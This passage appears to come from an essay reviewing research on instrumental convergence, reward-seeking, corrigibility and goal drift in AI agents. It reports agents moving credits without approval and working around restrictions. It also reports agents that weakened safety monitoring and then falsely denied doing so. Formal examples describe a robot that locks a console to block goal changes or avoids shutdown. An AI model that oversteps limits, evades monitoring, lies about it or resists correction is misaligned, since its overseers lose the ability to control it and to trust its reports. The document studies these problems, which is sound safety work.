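*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes a less dramatic test. An agent works in a simulated office system, where it can follow an official procedure or take a shortcut. In one of the seven tasks, a cloud service is about to run short of money. The agent can scale the service down and request an extension, or it can move credits from another team without approval. In another task, it can save a training run by disabling the controls that are about to end it.

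Each task has eight variants, and the researchers ran ten models three times on each, for 210 samples per variant. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 samples, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models produced 57 of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced none. Four variants matter most here:

| Variant | Official route | Shortcut | Samples with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Open | Forbidden, useful | 4 of 210 |
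| Blocked route | Blocked | Forbidden, useful | 37 of 210 |
| Permission | Open | Permitted, useful | 17 of 210 |
| No incentive | Open | Permitted, useless | 1 of 210 |

In the last two rows, the agent is allowed to take the shortcut, and the only difference is whether the shortcut is useful. When it isn't, the agent almost never takes it. In this respect the models resemble the obedient agent with 100 outcomes, which acquires a resource only when its goal needs it. Taking a permitted shortcut isn't disobedient, so the comparison shows that the models respond to usefulness, but not that they would break rules for a useful shortcut.

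The fixed penalty $c$ helps explain the first two rows. When the official route was open, agents succeeded through it in 95.7% of valid samples, so breaking a rule could add little. When the researchers blocked that route, the shortcut became the only way to finish, and its use rose by 15.7 percentage points. Even then, agents didn't use it in 173 of 210 samples. GPT-5.5, for instance, reported the shortfall and left the task incomplete, whereas GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits and wrote that finance would sort it out later. Some agents may have lacked the skill to use the shortcut, so the 173 samples may not all show restraint.

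Telling the agents that the task was critical did not change the rate. This suggests that the facts of the situation mattered more than urgent language, as one would expect if the models were working out what the task required. But in a small follow-up with the Gemini models and a blocked route, a reminder of the rules reduced use of the shortcut from 13 of 18 samples to 4.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't claim to have shown convergence across final goals. Each of their seven tasks has its own goal, workspace and shortcut, so a high rate in one task could mean that its goal calls for more resources or that its rule is easier to rationalise breaking. Three of the tasks account for 73 of the 86 cases.

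### A target that stays with the grader

All these tests assume that the instruction determines what the model is trying to do. Reinforcement learning could instead teach a model to aim for a high score from its grader, the automated process that evaluates its outputs. In terms of the goal mapping $M$, such a model pursues the same objective for every $g$. The instruction still influences its behaviour because it helps the model predict what the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the user asks for, ordinary testing can't distinguish this model from one that is trying to do as the user asks.

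In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell whether a model follows its grader or its developer's leadership. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader prefers single quotation marks in code and the company's leadership prefers double. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies were then given the same coding task. If each writes in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader rather than the leadership. The documents have to give the grader and the leadership opposite preferences, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might infer that everyone else shared it.

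The study applied the method to four checkpoints from an o3 training run that included no safety training. In 14 coding tests, the models' choices increasingly favored the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law as training progressed. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

The clearest result comes from a test of honesty in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. A test in which the model could falsify a report showed the same pattern.

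The method may be biased towards the grader. When Højmark and colleagues tried it on a model they had trained to please users, the results pointed slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They attribute this to the model's training, which is plausible. A constant bias wouldn't explain why the gap grew during o3's training, but that growth was uneven, with mixed evidence on two of the four main coding tests. The checkpoints were also intermediate versions of o3, not the version people used.

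Counting how many instructions make power-seeking optimal would be misleading for a model that pursued only its score. Interfering with the grader would be the best way to get a high score either under every instruction, including requests that need no power at all, or under none. The count would therefore describe the grading process rather than the users' goals. Such a model would also obey a shutdown command only while it believed that the grader rewarded obedience.

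### Incidents in October 2026

In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed cases outside fictional scenarios in which their agents had overstepped limits. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

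According to ABC News, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

The Anthropic cases resemble the variant of *Instrumental Choices* in which the agent's route to finishing the task is blocked. The OpenAI cases are more worrying for control, because weaker monitoring makes it harder to notice that an agent needs stopping. Each incident is a single run with a single instruction, so testing whether the task drove the behaviour would require replaying the incident with a task that the restriction didn't obstruct.

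Developers can prevent such actions without knowing the motive. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that Anthropic built after earlier incidents in the summer, which blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test environment before the action runs. Anthropic's review of recent evaluations also found that models had used misconfigured test environments but had not compromised any outside system.

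### Evidence of retargeting and evidence of prompting

Sorting the experiments by what differed between their conditions separates the two kinds of evidence:

| What differed | Where | Bearing on retargetability |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of a permitted shortcut | Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | Fairly direct, but only within each task |
| Shutdown during or after the task | Google DeepMind | Fairly direct, for one task |
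| Presence of a goal conflict and a threat | *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* | Suggestive, in a theatrical scenario |
| The task, with the same stop requests | Biyani and colleagues | Indirect, because the request is itself an instruction |
| Permission, priority or encouragement | Hoscilowicz, and the reworded prompts in the shutdown and blackmail tests | None, only susceptibility to prompts |
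| Stage of training | Alparslan and colleagues, Højmark and colleagues | About what training produces, including targets that instructions don't move |

The first two rows support one part of the argument for instrumental convergence. Current models sometimes use a means because it serves the task, and they mostly stop when it no longer does. Neither experiment shows that this happens for most tasks, and the low rates in *Instrumental Choices* suggest that models usually follow their trained norms when those norms conflict with the task.

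A direct test would keep the workspace, the wording of the rules and the available shortcut the same throughout. The agent would get twenty tasks, ten of which need another team's credits. The tester could then change the prices so that the other ten needed them. If the agent's behaviour changed with the prices, that would be retargeting in the theorem's sense.

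## Goals that change during an episode

Operators often change a task while an agent is working on it. A user may add a requirement, correct a mistake or give the agent a different job, and by then the agent may have rented servers or obtained passwords for the original task. This raises the questions of whether the agent will try to stop people from changing its current goal and what happens to the power it gained under an earlier one.

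### Three ways to score a change

Suppose the delivery robot is in the lab and earns 1 point for each step it spends there, with $\gamma=0.9$. An operator is walking to a console in the hall and will change the robot's goal to the storeroom after the third step. The robot can let this happen, or it can go to the hall at once, lock the console and be back in the lab on the second step. Its future return depends on how the training program scores the steps after a change:

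| Scoring rule | Robot allows the change | Robot locks the console |
|---|---|---|
| The goal never changes within a training episode | Not scored | Not scored |
| The goal in force at each step scores that step | 8.34 | 8.10 |
| The original goal scores the whole episode | 2.44 | 8.10 |

Most goal-conditioned training keeps the goal fixed within each episode, so the robot never encounters a change, and the other two rules would have given it the same scores in training. A network could have learned to pursue either its current goal or its original one, and the difference would show only if someone changed the goal during an episode. Similarly, the CoinRun agents could have learned to seek either the coin or the end of the level.

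If each step is scored by the goal in force at that step, the robot earns 2.44 in the lab and another 5.90 after it reaches the storeroom, for a total of 8.34, so it lets the operator change the goal. If the storeroom were one step further away, allowing the change would return only 7.75 and the robot would lock the console. An agent trained this way has a reason to resist new goals that are difficult to achieve, even though it has no attachment to its old one.

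If all rewards are based on the original goal, time in the storeroom brings no reward, and locking the console is better for any $\gamma$ above about 0.68. This assumes that the robot would go to the storeroom once its input changed, which is true if the network receives only the current input. If the network also stored the first goal, the robot could ignore the new one and stay in the lab, for a return of 9. It wouldn't need to lock the console, but the operator would still have lost control of it.

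### Being well placed for the next goal

Scoring by the current goal has a less obvious effect when the agent doesn't know its next goal. Suppose that after every move the training program redraws the goal with probability $h$, from a distribution $\nu$ that the agent can't influence. (The draw may return the same goal.) Let $V(s,g)$ be the best expected return from state $s$ when the goal is $g$.

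1. The agent collects $r_g(s)$ and chooses an action $a$, which takes it to a new state $s'$.
2. With probability $1-h$ the goal stays the same, and the return from there is $V(s',g)$.
3. With probability $h$ the program draws a new goal $g'$, and the return is $V(s',g')$. Averaged over the possible draws, this is $\bar V(s')=\sum_{g'}\nu(g')V(s',g')$.

The value function therefore satisfies

$$V(s,g)=r_g(s)+\gamma\max_a\mathbb{E}\left[(1-h)\,V(s',g)+h\,\bar V(s')\right].$$

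Substituting the equation into itself again and again gives

$$V(s,g)=\max_\pi\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\big(\gamma(1-h)\big)^t\left[r_g(s_t)+\gamma h\,\bar V(s_{t+1})\right].$$

The agent pursues its current goal with a lower discount factor, $\gamma(1-h)$, and at every step it also receives a bonus for being well placed to pursue a goal it doesn't have yet. The obedient agent with 100 outcomes did not acquire the extra resource under ten of its goals. An agent trained with redrawn goals might acquire it even under those ten, because it will probably need the resource for its next goal.

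The bonus resembles POWER, the average of how well an optimal agent could do from a state. If the program redraws the goal only once and then leaves it fixed, $\bar V$ is what Turner and colleagues call the average optimal value. Rearranging their definition of POWER gives

$$\bar V(s')=\bar r(s')+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\text{POWER}_\nu(s',\gamma),$$

where $\bar r(s')$ is the average reward in $s'$ over the goals in $\nu$. POWER leaves this reward out, but here the agent chose to go to $s'$, so the reward belongs in the sum.

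POWER and $\bar V$ differ more when the goal is redrawn repeatedly. POWER assumes that the agent can pursue each goal for as long as it likes, but $\bar V$ gives less weight to anything that takes a long time, since the goal may be replaced before the agent reaches it. The bigger difference is that $\bar V$ is part of the agent's own return, while POWER is a measure that an observer computes.

This can make an agent disobey a shutdown goal. Suppose the robot can move from any room to any other in one step, or power down permanently. The program draws three rooms and Off with equal probability, and it goes on redrawing and scoring after the robot has powered down. Here are the robot's returns when it is in a room and its goal is Off:

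| Chance $h$ of a redraw at each step | Power down now | Wait for another goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.45 | 3.53 |
| 0.5 | 2.86 | 3.89 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The robot obeys when $h$ is below about 0.22. Above that, it waits, because powering down would leave it stuck in the wrong place for most of its later goals. At $h=1$ the advantage of waiting disappears, because every goal is replaced before the robot can act on it. The designer can avoid the problem by freezing the goal once the robot obeys a shutdown command. Powering down then returns 9, and no other plan returns more.

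### The case for goal-content integrity

The classic argument says that an agent will protect its goal whatever that goal is. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives a short version, crediting Omohundro and Bostrom, which we can spell out as follows:

1. The agent now has the goal $g$.
2. If its goal changes to $g'$, its later actions will serve $g'$.
3. The change therefore makes $g$ less likely to be achieved.
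4. A rational agent takes the means to its goals, and keeping $g$ is one of those means.
5. So a rational agent will try to keep $g$, unless doing so sets $g$ back even more.

The review notes exceptions when others react to the agent's goals. For example, if people would switch off any agent that wanted only paperclips, such an agent might bring about more paperclips by adopting a more agreeable goal.

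Step 3 can also fail if the agent's goal includes more than the task in its input. If a language model's goal gives some weight to finishing a report, but more to doing what its user currently wants, the model loses little when the user cancels the report.

### The timing objection

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent better at achieving it. They reject step 4. Their own argument runs roughly like this:

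1. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has.
2. An agent that abandons a goal doesn't fail to achieve it while it still has that goal. The failure comes later.
3. By then the goal is no longer the agent's, so instrumental rationality doesn't require the agent to do anything about it.
4. There is therefore no time at which abandoning a goal makes the agent instrumentally irrational.

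The first premise is close to the usual definition of instrumental rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* describes an instrumentally rational person as one who adopts suitable means to her ends. Southan and his co-authors distinguish this from choosing one's ends for good reasons. An agent might have good reasons to keep a goal, such as believing that the alternative is morally wrong, but the instrumental convergence thesis is supposed to hold for agents that have no such reasons.

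Critics mostly attack the second premise. In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one critic adapts an example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and the wall will never be blue. The critic says Marian is irrational at the moment she decides not to press the button, because she still has the goal then and pressing the button is a necessary means to it.

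Southan and his co-authors anticipate this reply. They agree that it is normally irrational to throw away means you will need later, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the agent no longer has the goal when it fails to achieve it. The critic answers that an agent is irrational if it doesn't take the necessary means, whether or not the failure itself comes later. This seems right for any agent that chooses actions by predicting how well they will serve its present goal, because such an agent can foresee the failure, just as Marian can see on the first day that the wall will stay unpainted.

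The third premise is harder to dispute, but it may not matter. Several participants in the discussion say that a paperclip maximiser judges the whole future by its current goal, so the goal it will have later doesn't affect that judgement. One of them describes the disagreement using two sums that an agent could maximise. The first, $\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t)$, scores every later state by the agent's values at the start, $V_{t_0}$. The second, $\sum_t V_t(s_t)$, scores each state by the values the agent has at that step. An agent maximising the first sum protects its values. An agent maximising the second doesn't, but if it could rewrite itself, it would switch immediately to values that are very easy to satisfy.

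These sums are the last two scoring rules in the robot's table. Southan replies that the paper assumes neither, because it is about what rationality forbids, not what an AI will do. This description is fair, but it limits how reassuring the conclusion can be, because a robot that scores the future by its original goal will lock the console whether or not leaving it open would be irrational.

The objection does show that we can't infer how an agent will treat changes to its goal just from the fact that it has one. Southan finds it plausible that real AI systems will protect their goals for other reasons, for instance because people build them to resemble humans. With a goal-conditioned agent, we can look for those reasons in its training.

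### Removing the incentive

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) examined whether a designer could make an agent indifferent to a change in its goals. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, despite the usual incentives to resist. In their model, an agent has a normal utility function, a shutdown utility function that rewards only switching off, and a button that determines which one applies. The agent should obey the button without trying to prevent or cause its being pressed, and should make sure that any agents it builds obey the button too.

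Their starting point is an idea of Stuart Armstrong's known as utility indifference. When the goal changes from $g$ to $g'$ in state $s$, the agent receives a one-off payment equal to the difference between what it would have expected under the old goal and what it now expects under the new one:

$$V_g(s)-V_{g'}(s)$$

For the robot in the lab, staying there from the fourth step onwards is worth 6.56 and going to the storeroom is worth 5.90, so the compensating reward is 0.66. With this reward, allowing the change returns $2.44+5.90+0.66=9$, the same as if the operator had never come and more than the 8.1 from locking the console. After the change, the compensating reward is a constant that the robot can't affect, so the robot goes to the storeroom.

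A problem arises when the agent can influence what a button press is evidence of. Under one version of the proposal, an action's expected score equals its normal expected score given that nobody presses the button. Suppose a delivery fails half the time, and the robot can rig an alarm so that the operator presses the button exactly when the delivery fails. Given no press, the delivery always succeeds, so rigging the alarm raises the robot's expected score from 0.5 to 1, even though the robot delivers no more parcels. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news.

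The paper also considers a version in which the agent judges its actions by what would happen if something outside its control stopped the press. This removes the reason for rigging alarms, but the agent now plans as though nobody will ever press the button, so it has no reason to keep the button working. The robot would take a useful battery from the console if there were one, and it wouldn't bother to give a button to any helper it built. The paper concludes that none of its proposals meets all the requirements. A participant in the discussion of the timing objection thinks that later attempts to formalise such indifference have not succeeded either.

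The compensatory reward for a goal change also has to be accurate. If the agent overestimates the old goal's value, the reward is too large and the agent gains by provoking changes. If it underestimates that value, it gains by preventing them. A trained network only estimates these values, and its estimates may be particularly bad for goals it has rarely received.

### Power left over from earlier goals

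Even an agent that is perfectly indifferent to being given new goals can keep what it acquired under old ones. Suppose the agent that rented ten servers for the shop's sale also obtained an administrator password and permission to spend $5,000. When the operator asks it to translate a letter the next day, it may still have both.

The translation goal doesn't reward giving up any of these things. Closing the accounts takes time that the agent could spend on the letter, and the letter scores just as well if the servers are still running. If training scored each step by the goal active at that step, the agent also has a reason to keep the servers, because a later task may need them. A new goal rewards giving up power only if it mentions that power or if holding it lowers the agent's score, as it would if the goal were to cut the shop's computing bill.

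The operator can therefore redirect what the agent does next, but changing the goal does not undo what the agent has already gained. The operator's choice of goal before the sale determined whether the agent had ten servers, but after the sale the agent has them under nearly every goal, including shutdown.

This weakens the reassurance that modest requests provide. Suppose only 5% of requests need a certain resource, the requests are independent of each other, and the agent never gives the resource up. The probability that it has the resource after $k$ requests is

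$$1-0.95^k.$$

The probability that the agent has acquired the resource is 5% after one request, 51% after 14 and 92% after 50. In a log of individual requests, the agent would rarely appear to acquire anything, although it very likely has the resource by the end of a long session. If passwords expired and budgets closed at the end of each task, the probability would return to 5% for each new request. The operator could also request the clean-up as a separate task, but someone would have to remember everything the agent had gained.

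### Goal drift in language models

Researchers who study goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from the goal it was given, have tested something close to this. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The models had to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund, but first they had to maximise profit temporarily as a means to that end. By the end of this first phase, more than 95% of each portfolio was in stocks that suited the profit goal. Their instructions for the second phase were to sell high-emission stocks.

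The study scored two kinds of drift from 0 to 1. Drift through action meant spending the budget on the wrong stocks or failing to invest it. Drift through inaction meant keeping stocks bought for the old goal. Inaction scores were consistently higher across models and conditions. Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly drifted through action when it faced no other pressure, but it kept more of its old stocks the longer the profit phase lasted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, even after a profit phase of more than 90,000 tokens, and drifted slightly through inaction only in the hardest conditions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 steps.

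The models seem to have drifted because they were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour, and probably not to protect the profit goal. When Arike and colleagues replaced the models' earlier responses with random text, drift grew with the number of meaningless examples, and the models most prone to drift in the main experiment were affected most. Replacing the profit phase with one long filler message had much less effect. However, most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

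Newer models drift less from their goals, but most didn't undo investments made under an earlier goal. Using the same simulation, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inherited Goal Drift* that every model except GPT-4o mini stuck to a profit goal through 30 steps of messages urging it to care about emissions. In another test, GPT-4o mini followed a temporary emissions goal for 32 steps and continued for 10 steps after it should have switched to profit, before a newer model took over. Most of the newer models identified the profit goal and invested new money to pursue it, but they didn't sell the environmental stocks they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within 10 steps.

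A portfolio of green stocks doesn't give a model power over anyone, and these models failed to do something their instructions required. The agent with the ten servers has no such instruction, so it has more reason to keep them. However, in a simulated emergency room, where the models only had to reorder a queue of patients, most recovered fully after a similar handover.

Menon and colleagues also tested whether models would switch to a replacement goal. After 15 steps of maximising profit, they rewrote the system prompt to require low emissions, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched straight away, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned on. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept maximising profit. They may have missed the new prompt among all the messages about the old goal.

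When users announce a change, models usually try to follow it. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted web-browsing agents about 60% of the way through a task and judged the result by the final request. When the interruption added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 91 of 165 tasks, compared with 22 when it never received the addition. Mistral Large 3 completed 36 with the addition and 14 without it. Most successes came within ten actions of the update. The failures look more like a lack of skill than resistance, since the agents often kept working for longer before failing.

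A goal can also lose its influence without anyone changing the input. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 12 tasks in a row under a standing rule, such as skipping a security check to make the program faster. Comments in the code argued against the rule. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but by the ninth task broke it in every run. When the rule instead favoured security and the comments argued for speed, it showed little drift. If this agent was protecting any goal, that goal came from its training rather than its prompt.

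The best-known evidence of goal protection also concerns trained values. Arike and colleagues cite work by Greenblatt and others in which language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being prompted to. The drift experiments can't show whether a model would protect an assigned goal in the same way, because the model had no way to block the change in any of them.

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses drift by training a separate agent to steer the working models back when they wander from the task, leaving those models unchanged. Menon and colleagues warn that agents which hold firmly to their goals may also be harder to correct. Their results suggest that an agent can hold its goal under pressure and still be correctable, since GPT-5.1 resisted pressure better than any other model they tested but took up a new goal as soon as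 the system prompt changed.
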